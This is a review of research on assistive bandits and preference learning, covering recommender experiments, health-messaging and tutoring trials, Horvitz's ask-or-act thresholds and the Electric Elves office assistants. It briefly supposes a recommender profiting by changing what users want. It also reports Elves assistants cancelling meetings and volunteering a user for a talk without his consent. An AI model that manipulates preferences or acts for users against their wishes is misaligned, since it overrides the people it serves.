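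In another version, the assistant chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the user pull one. An assistant trained for users who were still learning their preferences first tried the arms on the user's behalf, then watched which one the user chose, and pulled that one for the rest of the game. An assistant trained for users who already knew their preferences skipped the step of trying the arms. This suggests that an assistant should let users experience the options before inferring much from their choices, a rule that a builder could test on people.

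Correcting how people learn can also go wrong. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated users who dislike risk. Their assistant could see what kind of outcome each pull of an arm produced, but not what it was worth to the user, and it tried to correct for the users' bias against risk. When the risky arm was better, the average return rose from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), while an unbiased player averaged 100.4. When the safe arm was better, the bias helped users, and correcting for it lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2. In both cases the assistant knew the exact size of the bias, which no real assistant would.

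### Fifty-two people and some slot machines

No published study appears to have tested the assistive bandit itself on people. In that model, the assistant intercepts the user's choices and can't see the payouts. In the closest experiment, from *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 online workers played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, with and without an assistant. The player picked a machine, saw which one the assistant suggested, and could then choose any of them. This assistant also learned from the payouts, so it had an easier task than Chan's.

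An algorithm's own results were a poor guide to how well it would advise people. People playing alone had an average regret of 23, as did UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried. A variant of UCB that explores less as the game nears its end had an average regret of 22 alone. It was the only assistant that improved on people's unaided results, and people advised by it also did better than it did by itself. Their average regret was 6 points lower than that of people advised by ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms' own results differed by only one point.

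Players immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once in 30 pulls, but the advice affected their later choices. Playing alone, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the best assistant would have suggested, and with its advice they took fewer than two. In Chan's model, the user follows the same learning rule whatever the assistant does, whereas these players changed theirs.

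The participants also learned in different ways. Pandya and colleagues sorted them by hand into 21 who explored first and then settled down, and 31 who kept exploring throughout. Most of the first group got their best score with the UCB variant. In the second group, 39% did best with a cruder algorithm that usually repeats whatever has given the most reward so far, and only 16% did best with the UCB variant. The researchers drew these groups after seeing the data, so the difference needs to be tested on new data. It fits the simulations, in which no single assistant suited every learner.

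The slot machines paid points and a small cash bonus, so the players were learning about the machines rather than their own tastes. A number on a screen is also much easier to remember and compare than how much someone enjoyed a meal.

### The same comics in a different order

In all of these models, users may be wrong about how much they will like something, but how much they like it doesn't change. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that liking doesn't change in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. They paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each from 1 to 9. The series were a family strip, an office strip, a gag strip and two political strips, one liberal and one conservative.

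Forty people rotated through the five series, and another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, in the same order within each series. If enjoyment depended only on the comic, the two groups should have given each series about the same average rating.

People who rotated rated the liberal political series 0.57 points higher (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), the conservative series 0.45 higher, and the family series 0.29 higher. Ratings of the office and gag series showed no clear difference. These differences appeared within half an hour.

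The interval is probably too narrow, because Liu and colleagues resampled the ratings separately for each comic, which ignores that some people rate everything higher than others do. They also ran a test that reshuffled whole participants between the two groups, and its result was in the same direction. But few people read 50 comics in one sitting, so boredom may have mattered more than it would in ordinary reading.

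The effect of order differed sharply by reading habit, which the averages don't show. People who seldom read comics liked every series better in rotation, by between 0.55 and 1.48 points, while daily readers liked every series better in blocks, by between 0.39 and 0.69 points. Perhaps newcomers want variety and enthusiasts prefer to stay with one series for a while. But only 16 daily readers got the blocks, and if several of them were generous raters, that would have raised the ratings of all five series. Giving each person both orders, with different comics, would help to settle this.

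If order does matter, we can't rely on guarantees that assume fixed payouts. Suppose a comic is worth 7 after one from a different series and 5 after one from the same series. Someone who always reads the same series gets about 5 per comic, while someone who alternates between two series gets 7. An algorithm that settles on one series has almost no regret by the usual measure, which compares it with always choosing the best single series, even though the reader loses 2 points on every comic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm should instead be compared with a policy that adapts as preferences change.

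Chan's remedy for lock-in depends on the same assumption. It works because the user's average for an arm approaches the arm's true value after enough tries. If enjoyment depends on what came before, there may be no single value to approach, and the scheduled tries may change how much the user likes the arm. In that case the proof no longer guarantees that the remedy will work, though it could still work with real users.

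The false assumption that preferences are fixed did little visible harm. Liu and colleagues also had several standard bandit algorithms choose comics for other participants. Under UCB, which makes this assumption, people's ratings totalled 324 on average, compared with 319 for people who chose each series themselves and 302 for those who read in blocks. Totals varied far more between individuals than between these groups. People who chose for themselves were slightly more likely to say the comics had captured their preferences well (81%, against 75% with UCB), so the total rating may have missed something they valued.

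### Recommenders that never find out

Researchers have tested bandit algorithms in health programmes and teaching, but recommender systems are the ones that most often serve people who are still exploring. A video app can record what someone clicks on and how long they watch, but not how much they enjoyed it. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues modelled a system that suggests items to a user who can only accept or reject them. The user learns from each accepted item and rejects one only when another is clearly better. This reverses Chan's arrangement because the user makes the final decision.

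People who are still learning what they like accept nearly everything at first, so the system learns much more from a rejection than from an acceptance. Yao and colleagues prove that the number of suggestions needed to find the best item, with a chance of error δ, can grow in proportion to 1/δ. It would grow only with log(1/δ) if the system could see the user's enjoyment. Cutting the chance of error from 10% to 1% could therefore take about ten times as many suggestions, compared with about twice as many if enjoyment were visible. The proof assumes that tastes are fixed, and the experiments used only simulated users.

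A field experiment from 2022 suggests that real systems can get stuck in much the same way as the cook. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped after showing a user one.

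Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, not to a change in people's tastes. On their account, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. The campaign made it show those videos, just as scheduled nights would make the cook try the new spice mix again.

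The lasting effect is strong evidence that one video can change what a system does for weeks, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in users' recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. Luo and colleagues argue that categories popular with the same viewers rise together, but people who stay up later may also watch different things. The extra viewing does not show that the system served its users better, since the campaign was meant to get them to sleep. A system that can change what people watch may also gain by changing what they want, which is a separate problem from failing to learn what they want.

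### Does it pay to model changing tastes?

Recent tests with real users support showing people new things. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to work out what a viewer might want to see next. In a live test on a platform with about 100 million users, adding it to the existing recommender raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues had a language model summarise each viewer's interests and suggest related topics that were new to them. Viewer satisfaction and exploration rose in live tests. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that its live recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of existing models.

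None of these tests compared a model of changing tastes with an otherwise similar model of fixed tastes. Each added a language model's general knowledge to the recommender, which could explain the gains even if every viewer's tastes stayed the same. People with fixed tastes also benefit from seeing things they have never tried.

Past data can't easily settle the question. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures how people's Amazon reviews shift between product types over time and concludes that changing preferences are the norm. But someone who buys a tent and then a sleeping bag may have wanted to go camping all along. One of its measures counts items that the person hasn't reviewed before, and since few people review the same product twice, it can be high even when tastes are stable. Its model of change also assumes that tastes move in a steady direction, and the paper suggests that this may not help,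 or may even hurt, users whose interests swing back and forth. Offline tests also have the opposite bias, because the usual scores reward a system for repeating what people did before, as *NEXT* points out.

People also differ in how much novelty they want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds large differences between users that don't show up in averages. A recommender that gives everyone more variety may therefore help newcomers but annoy people who already know what they like.

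### Finding out through conversation

Unlike a bandit, a chatbot can explain the options. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. None could state a preference on all ten straight away. Sometimes they needed to see examples or hear an explanation first. They gave a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any answer as a preference, so some of these may have been guesses that the person would drop in a real shop.

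They then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who could express a preference only after the assistant had helped them form it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences, but after a conversation the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model got above 56% in conversation in any of the three product areas. All five asked questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained a technical feature. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are dated, but the distinction between asking people what they want and helping them work it out is likely to stay relevant for longer.

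Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with real users in *DiscoverLLM*. They trained a small language model with simulated users who start with a vague idea and discover what they want by seeing drafts and options. Then 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted.

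With the trained model, 84% of people rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% with the original and 72% with the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the trained model beat the original by one person out of 25. It also reached high ratings earlier in the conversation, and some participants felt that it had anticipated what they wanted. Others complained that it offered too many options, or that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. The result is promising for a model of users who are still making up their minds, but the margin is far too small to show that such a model beats a simpler one.

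Kim and colleagues assumed that people's wishes become more specific during a conversation and never reverse. They checked this against all 75 conversations and found a real change of mind in only four. For a single piece of writing, treating the user's preferences as fixed but partly undiscovered may therefore be accurate enough. The comic readers, by contrast, read one comic after another, and what they had just read seems to have changed how much they enjoyed the next one.

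## How have bandit algorithms done in health programmes and teaching?

Health programmes and teaching are good places to test bandit algorithms because behaviour such as brushing and walking is easier to measure than enjoyment. A toothbrush with sensors can record how long its owner brushed, and a phone can count steps. The assistant chooses which help to give, or whom to give it to, then measures the response and uses it to choose again. Researchers can also randomly assign people to the algorithm or to something simpler.

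The assistant's task is easier here than in an assistance game. Unlike the assistant in Chan and colleagues' bandit, it sees the reward and doesn't have to interpret the user's requests. The programme's designers have already chosen the goal, such as more brushing, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. A good result shows that an algorithm can find help that works, but gives little evidence of whether it could learn what someone wants.

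### Whom to call this week

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90% of these women live below the international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening, but the workers can call only a few hundred women a week.

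The researchers treated the choice of whom to call as a restless bandit. Each woman is an arm, and in any week she is either listening or not. The arms are "restless" because women stop and resume listening whether or not anybody calls them, whereas an ordinary arm changes only when it is pulled. For each woman, the model needs four probabilities of listening next week, one for each combination of whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call.

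Finding the best calling plan is at least as hard as the hidden-goal problems that Fern and colleagues studied. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in which the planner scores each arm separately and pulls those with the highest scores. A woman's score, called her Whittle index, is the smallest reward for not calling her that would make not calling as good a choice as calling her.

Suppose Asha and Meera have both stopped listening, and a call would raise each woman's chance of listening next week by 20 percentage points. Without a call, Asha has a 60% chance of resuming next week, and once she is listening she has an 80% chance of continuing each week. Meera has only a 10% chance of resuming, but a 90% chance of continuing. If a call has no effect on a woman who is already listening, and later weeks count as much as earlier ones, the indexes are:

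- Asha: 0.2 × 1/(1 − (0.8 − 0.6)) = 0.25 weeks of listening
- Meera: 0.2 × 1/(1 − (0.9 − 0.1)) = 1 week of listening

The call to Meera is worth four times as much because Asha would probably have come back soon anyway. A rule that looked only one week ahead would rate the two calls equally. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which such a rule could do worse than calling women at random.

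### What the calls achieved

Mate and colleagues then ran a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, randomly divided into three equal groups. The first group received no extra calls. Health workers called an average of 225 women a week from the second group, in order of enrolment, and the same number from the third, chosen by Whittle index.

The group without extra calls lost 1,944 weeks of listening, compared with what it would have had if everyone had kept listening as they did at the start. Calling in order of enrolment prevented 101 of these losses, or 5.2%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Calling by index prevented 622, or 32% (p = 0.044). Calling by index therefore saved about 39 weeks of listening per hundred calls, compared with six for calling by enrolment. The evidence that the index beat calling by enrolment is weaker (p = 0.098).

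It is also unclear how much of the gain came from planning ahead. In the first week, every call chosen by index went to a woman who had stopped listening, whereas 36% of the calls made by enrolment went to women who were still listening. A health worker could have avoided those calls by using a list of women who had missed the previous week's messages, but the trial had no group that used this simpler rule.

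The researchers had to change the model to make it usable. Individual women's records were too short to estimate four probabilities, so they sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters and gave each new woman the probabilities of the cluster she most resembled. ARMMAN also discouraged repeated calls, and the version it later used allowed only one per woman, so a model designed to plan a series of calls was used to choose the best week for a single call.

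A second trial tested decision-focused learning, which trains the model directly on the estimated results of its choices. Normally, researchers train the model to predict women's behaviour accurately and then use the predictions to rank the women. But accuracy matters only where it changes who gets a call. Suppose calling one woman is worth 0.30 weeks, calling another is worth 0.20, and the planner can call only one. A model that estimates 0.24 and 0.26 is off by 0.06 for each woman but picks the wrong one. A model that estimates 0.60 and 0.10 is much less accurate but picks the right one.

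The trial had three groups of 3,000 women, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report that the model trained for decisions prevented 31% of the loss in engagement, while the model trained for prediction prevented 10%. Milli and Dragan similarly found that a model that predicted people's steps better was no better at inferring what they wanted. The 10% is far below the 32% from the first trial, even though health workers made about three times as many calls per woman in this trial. The women and the prediction method were different, so the benefit in one trial is a poor guide to the benefit in the next.

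### From listening to health

ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and it served more than 350,000 mothers. But listening to messages is only useful if it improves health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) was an early attempt to measure whether it does, and the results were inconclusive. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) was another attempt, with 34,453 women. It compared women who had answered a call with similar control-group women whom the algorithm would have chosen.

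Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who got calls and fell by 8.5% in the control group. Of 23 survey questions about health, Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three. After giving birth, 30.6% of the women who got calls were taking calcium, compared with 24.4% of the control group (p = 0.041), and 28.3% were taking iron, compared with 23.4% (p = 0.098). The third question asked for the baby's birth weight, and 83.6% gave an answer counted as correct, compared with 76.6% (p = 0.008).

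This is weak evidence of better health. With 23 questions, chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and the three differences appeared in only two of the trial's three cohorts. The birth weight question is also a strange test of knowledge, because the correct answer was any weight of 2.5 kg or more, and 99% of both groups said they knew the weight. The comparison may also favour the calls, because it left out women who didn't pick up the health worker's call but couldn't leave out their counterparts in the control group. Even a clear benefit would have shown only that calls help, because nobody in the control group received calls chosen by a simpler method.

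### Learning while the trial runs

ARMMAN's model learned from past records, but some phone-based programmes use a bandit that keeps learning from its users. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial for people with raised blood pressure, in which an algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling, the rule one of Chan's simulated learners followed.

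The designers had first run a 42-day micro-randomised trial with 37 inactive adults. This kind of trial randomly assigns each person to get a suggestion or not at every decision point, so each person provides many small experiments. The designers used the results to set the new algorithm's starting estimates.

Oralytics, a programme for people at risk of dental disease, had less to start from. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that the programme's designers had brushing records from 32 people who had received no messages, so the records showed how people brush but not how they respond to messages. In the main trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 79 people used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days, and the algorithm decided twice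 a day whether to send them a message.

A plain bandit handles delayed effects poorly because it credits a prompt only with the brushing that comes next. If a prompt adds 10 seconds tonight but irritates the user into brushing 20 seconds less tomorrow, the bandit records a gain of 10 seconds. Trella and colleagues added an estimate of later effects to the reward, so that the bandit behaved more like an assistant planning in an MDP. To limit habituation, the algorithm took into account how many prompts the person had recently received, and the app almost never repeated a message.

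The designers also prepared for missing data. Every morning, the algorithm drew up a 70-day schedule of prompts for each person. When the service failed for two days in November 2023 and again in January 2024, phones could follow the last schedule they had received. If the algorithm couldn't make a schedule, a coin toss decided each prompt. The algorithm didn't learn from incomplete records. Even so, an engineering fault made the data from seven people unusable.

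The algorithm had only 140 decisions per person to learn from, so it learned a single policy from everyone's data, even though the designers expected people to differ. They later compared this with separate learning for each person, in a simulation based on 72 participants. Pooling the data gave an average of 69.7 seconds on the brushing measure, and separate learning gave 69.4. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the gain was tiny and came from simulated participants.

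The algorithm did not control the timing of prompts. Participants said when they usually brushed, and prompts arrived up to an hour before then. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that these times stayed fixed throughout the trial, so a participant whose routine changed could get a prompt after brushing. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) uses the recorded brushing times of 68 participants to evaluate a way of scheduling prompts around people's actual habits.

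An algorithm that chooses partly at random can also seem to have learned something when it hasn't. In the HeartSteps trial, the algorithm's forecasts for some of the 91 users looked like personalisation, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes a way to test whether they were. Researchers rerun the algorithm many times in a simulation where the prompt has no effect, then check whether the real trial's results look different.

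Trella and colleagues applied this test to 16 situations. The algorithm seems to have learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and hasn't opened the app. It also seems to have learned that they don't help in the morning when someone is already brushing well, has had several prompts and has been using the app. But an apparent benefit for poor brushers in the morning was probably due to chance. The paper leaves the effect on brushing to a separate analysis, so it doesn't show whether anyone brushed better.

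### Do the messages get people walking?

Two trials of walking programmes compared a bandit with randomly chosen messages. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) studied people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19% with messages chosen by a bandit, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood.

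The result is less impressive in absolute terms, because both groups ended at similar step counts. The bandit group rose from an estimated 3,197 steps a day to about 3,800, while the random group rose from 3,698 to about 3,760. Some of the bandit group's gain may therefore reflect a recovery from an unusually low start. The analysis also covered only 168 people, fewer than the 276 planned, and an average of 20 days of step data was missing per person. The bandit group received more messages too, but that alone probably doesn't explain its gain, because the random group did no better than people who received no daily messages.

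Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger trial with 13,463 Fitbit users, none of whom were paid. For one group, a bandit chose the theme of each day's message from six options, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and whether to send it in the morning or afternoon. Other groups received random messages, messages chosen by fixed rules based on their survey answers about barriers to exercise, or no messages. The table shows how many more daily steps the bandit group gained than each of the others.

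| Comparison group | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen for their main test, only the difference from no messages was significant. That comparison was not one of the four they had specified as primary, none of which was significant. The analysis also left out 43% of the people who enrolled, many because they withdrew or didn't wear the device enough. The bandit probably helped people walk a little more at first, but it is uncertain whether it continued to do better than random messages.

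The fixed rules came from an established theory of behaviour change but did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that a single survey can't capture people's changing circumstances. Yet the bandit relied most on characteristics that hardly change, such as age, weight and earlier walking habits. Another possible explanation is that the rules addressed barriers in ways people disliked. The rules most often sent messages about physical opportunities for exercise, which people rated lowest, while the bandit favoured messages about ability, which people rated highest.

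An algorithm may also add little when users can choose for themselves. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* reports a field study in which people given goals by an algorithm increased their walking by 616 steps a day, and people who set their own goals by 542. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72).

### Vocabulary is easier to schedule than fractions

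Teaching has used these models for longer than health care has. In 1962 Richard Smallwood wrote a dissertation on machines that adapt their teaching to the student, and this work led his student Edward Sondik to study planning in POMDPs in general. A student's knowledge is a natural example of a hidden state, since a right answer may be a guess.

A review of experiments up to the end of 2018 found about 40 that compared lessons sequenced by reinforcement learning with lessons sequenced in other ways. In 21 of them, the learned sequence beat every alternative. It helped only weaker students in four, beat some of the alternatives in another four, made no significant difference in ten and did worse in one.

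Success depended heavily on the task. When students studied separate pairs, such as foreign words and their translations, the sequence the algorithm had learned beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies. When one topic depended on another, as in fractions, no study found that it beat all the alternatives.

The reviewers attribute much of this difference to psychological theory. Researchers know that people remember words better when practice is spread out, and they have good models of forgetting. In 1972 Richard Atkinson used a model in which each German word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Students who followed the sequence based on this model did 108% better than students who practised words at random, while students who chose their own words did 53% better than the random group. The two vocabulary studies that found no difference used a model without forgetting,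 which gives an algorithm no reason to return to a word the student has learned. Nobody has an equally good theory of how learning one part of mathematics affects learning the next.

But the vocabulary studies had other advantages. The material was usually new to the students, so they started from a similar point, and each word could be treated separately. The comparisons were also often weak. Of the 24 studies that favoured the learned sequence, either for all students or for weaker ones, 17 compared it only with random sequences or with other learned sequences that had no record of success. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found that the learned sequence had a clear advantage over the alternatives.

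The reviewers had also run their own experiment with a fractions tutor. They first simulated their teaching policy with several models of how students learn, and it did better than the alternative under each one. With real students, it made no significant difference. The students differed from those in the earlier data, and the problems came in a different order. Checking a policy against several models is safer than relying on one, but all the models can share the same error.

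*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* tried to do without a detailed theory by scheduling an online course with no labels for the skills each activity taught. Its model compared favourably with two simpler methods when the researchers considered learning, the number of assignments and dropout together. That is encouraging for course designers, but it doesn't show that students learned more, because the comparison combined all three outcomes.

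### How much of the theory survived?

The algorithms have transferred to some extent. Whittle's index worked well enough for ARMMAN to use it for years, and a bandit chose better walking messages than fixed rules did, at least for a month. In both cases, the theory didn't specify which people to treat as alike or what to count as a reward, so designers had to decide.

The guarantees have transferred much less. Whittle's method comes close to the best possible plan under certain conditions when there are very many arms, but this assumes that the planner knows the probabilities, which ARMMAN's planners had to estimate. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) presents a method that learns the probabilities while choosing whom to call, and *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) presents one that also allows them to change over time, but both papers test their methods in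 simulations using ARMMAN's data. Standard regret bounds don't directly cover Oralytics either, because its designers altered the reward and applied one policy to people who respond differently.

Randomising and measuring has transferred best, because it can reveal that a model is wrong. Lee and colleagues needed a group receiving random messages to discover that their theory-based rules added nothing. But learning from everyone's data makes the statistics harder, because one person's response affects the messages that others receive. Lee and colleagues warn that some results for the bandit group may look more certain than they are.

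Even a precise trial can measure the wrong outcome. ARMMAN's algorithm counts it as a loss when a woman stops listening, even if she has already learned what she needed. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that extra listening made little difference in their third cohort because those women already listened often and the messages repeat important advice. Mate and colleagues didn't interview the women in their trial or ask for feedback, so they could tell which calls kept women listening but not which women wanted a call.

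## When should an assistant act, ask or wait?

ARMMAN's algorithm chose which women to call but couldn't ask whether they wanted a call. Many other assistants can ask, but every question interrupts the user, and some turn out to be unnecessary. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a simple rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

### The two thresholds

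Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated the rule with LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It had learned to estimate this from about 1,000 messages, half of which were about scheduling. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

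Each option is worth one amount if the user wants the service and another if the user doesn't. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the assistant takes the option with the highest expected utility. If it can only act or do nothing, the two are equally good when p equals

p* = C / (B + C)

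B is how much the user gains when the assistant provides a service they want, and C is how much they lose when it provides one they don't. If an unwanted appointment harms the user three times as much as a wanted one helps, the assistant should act only when p is above 0.75.

Suppose the assistant can also ask. Acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and −1 if not, asking is worth 0.6 if the user wants it and −0.2 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility is 2p − 1 for acting and 0.8p − 0.2 for asking. Asking beats doing nothing once p passes 0.25, and acting beats asking once p passes 0.67. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.2, while acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.

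The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment might reduce utility by 3 and an unwanted question by 0.6. The assistant should then do nothing when p is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.86, and act when it is above 0.86. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant does nothing about a service they want. This lowers the threshold between doing nothing and asking, but not the one between asking and acting.

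The prediction that an uncertain assistant will ask holds only if a question does little harm compared with a mistake. Suppose a question is more of a nuisance, worth only 0.4 if the user wants the service and −0.4 if not. The thresholds for asking rather than waiting and for acting rather than asking are then both 0.5, so asking is never better than both acting and waiting, even when the assistant has no idea what the user wants.

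LookOut was also designed to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared. It gave users time to read a message before offering help, and more time for longer messages, based on Horvitz's measurements of how long several users took to begin scheduling. But Horvitz reported no trial of the thresholds themselves, so although LookOut shows how to apply the rule, we can't tell from it whether the rule makes people better off.

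### The Office Assistant

Horvitz had already tried to bring similar ideas to Microsoft Office. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated which of about 40 problems a user was having and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. It offered help only if that probability passed a threshold, which the user could change with a slider. For example, it might offer help after someone had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

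Microsoft left this threshold out of Office 97. The Office Assistant, best known as a paperclip called Clippy, used the Lumiere project's methods to work out what users needed, but only when they asked for help. Separate, simple rules decided when it popped up with a tip. In *Lumiere Project*, an online account of the work, Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried these pop-ups would distract people.

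In 2001 Microsoft announced that Office XP would turn off Clippy, the Office Assistant, by default, saying the software was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. No expected-utility rule decided when Clippy appeared, so it is a poor example of decision theory failing in practice. Microsoft didn't ship the researchers' version, so we don't know whether it would have annoyed people less.

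### Electric Elves with a learned rule

In the Electric Elves project, a research group at the University of Southern California used decision-theoretic assistants in its own office. Almost a dozen assistants ran continuously for seven months (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008, *Electric Elves*). Each worked for one person, tracking their whereabouts through a calendar, computer activity and a GPS device. It could reschedule meetings, volunteer the person to give a talk and help order lunch.

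The assistant's hardest regular decision was what to do when a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting. The user usually knew best but might not answer a message, and everyone else at the meeting had to wait while the assistant waited for a reply.

In the first version, the assistants learned from examples. For each decision, an assistant recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). It then built two decision trees from the answers, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. The assistant used one tree to decide whether to ask the user, and the other to decide what to do if it acted alone.

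Early tests were promising. But when a user didn't answer, the assistant waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted on its own. In round-the-clock use, this version made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
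- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out.
- Another assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

The time limit made assistants act because five minutes had passed, even though they were no surer of what the user wanted. Under Horvitz's rule, p could still be well below the threshold for acting. The repeated delays are also a problem for that rule if the assistant applies it to each decision separately. Each five-minute delay may do little enough harm to be worthwhile on its own, but 50 of them add up to more than four hours.

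### Electric Elves with planning

The researchers then replaced the decision trees with MDPs. For each meeting, the state included the time, the user's location, any reply from the user, and changes already made to the schedule. The assistant could wait, ask the user, delay the meeting, cancel it, or tell the other attendees whether the user was coming.

The reward included the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, minus penalties for contacting the user, keeping colleagues waiting and moving the meeting. The penalty was larger for a message to a mobile phone than for one on the user's computer screen, and it was infinite for the fourth delay of the same meeting.

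Because an MDP plans ahead, an assistant could ask the user and still take the decision back later. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes an assistant that asks the user what to do five minutes before a meeting. If the user hasn't arrived by the starting time, it waits another five minutes, then delays the meeting by 15 minutes without further permission.

Scerri and colleagues used a simpler model to compare plans of this kind. A plan's value is the quality of the decision minus penalties for waiting for it and for any delay to the meeting, averaged over the user's possible reply times. The table gives their results for a small meeting in which the user has an active part.

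| User's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act if there is no reply | Ask, delay the meeting, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The enormous losses come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. But the table shows why the first version failed. Asking is much better than acting at once, provided the assistant eventually stops waiting for a reply. The MDPs often delayed a meeting before asking, which gave the user more time to answer.

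As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for moving a meeting, the number of situations in which the MDP would ask a question rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a wrong decision did little harm, so the assistant could decide alone. When it was high, the assistant could be confident that it should leave the time unchanged. Raising the value placed on colleagues' time had a similar effect, but for a different reason. When that value was high, the assistant couldn't risk waiting for a slow reply.

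The assistants held auctions to choose the speaker at research meetings, and deciding when to close the bidding turned out not to need an MDP. The costs hardly changed from one meeting to the next, so the best plan was always to consult the group's leader and then act if there was no reply. The researchers wrote this plan in three lines of code. On past auctions, it closed the bidding within a few hours of when the MDP had.

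### What happened in the office

Several people began using the assistants every day only after the MDPs replaced the decision trees. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the system monitored 1,128 meetings and that 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically by the assistants and 55 by people. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings over seven months, so the totals are uncertain. They too found that the assistants usually made at least half of the meeting delays without being told to.

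The group sent few emails about late arrivals, and the assistants ordered many lunches. According to Scerri and colleagues, no assistant repeated the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

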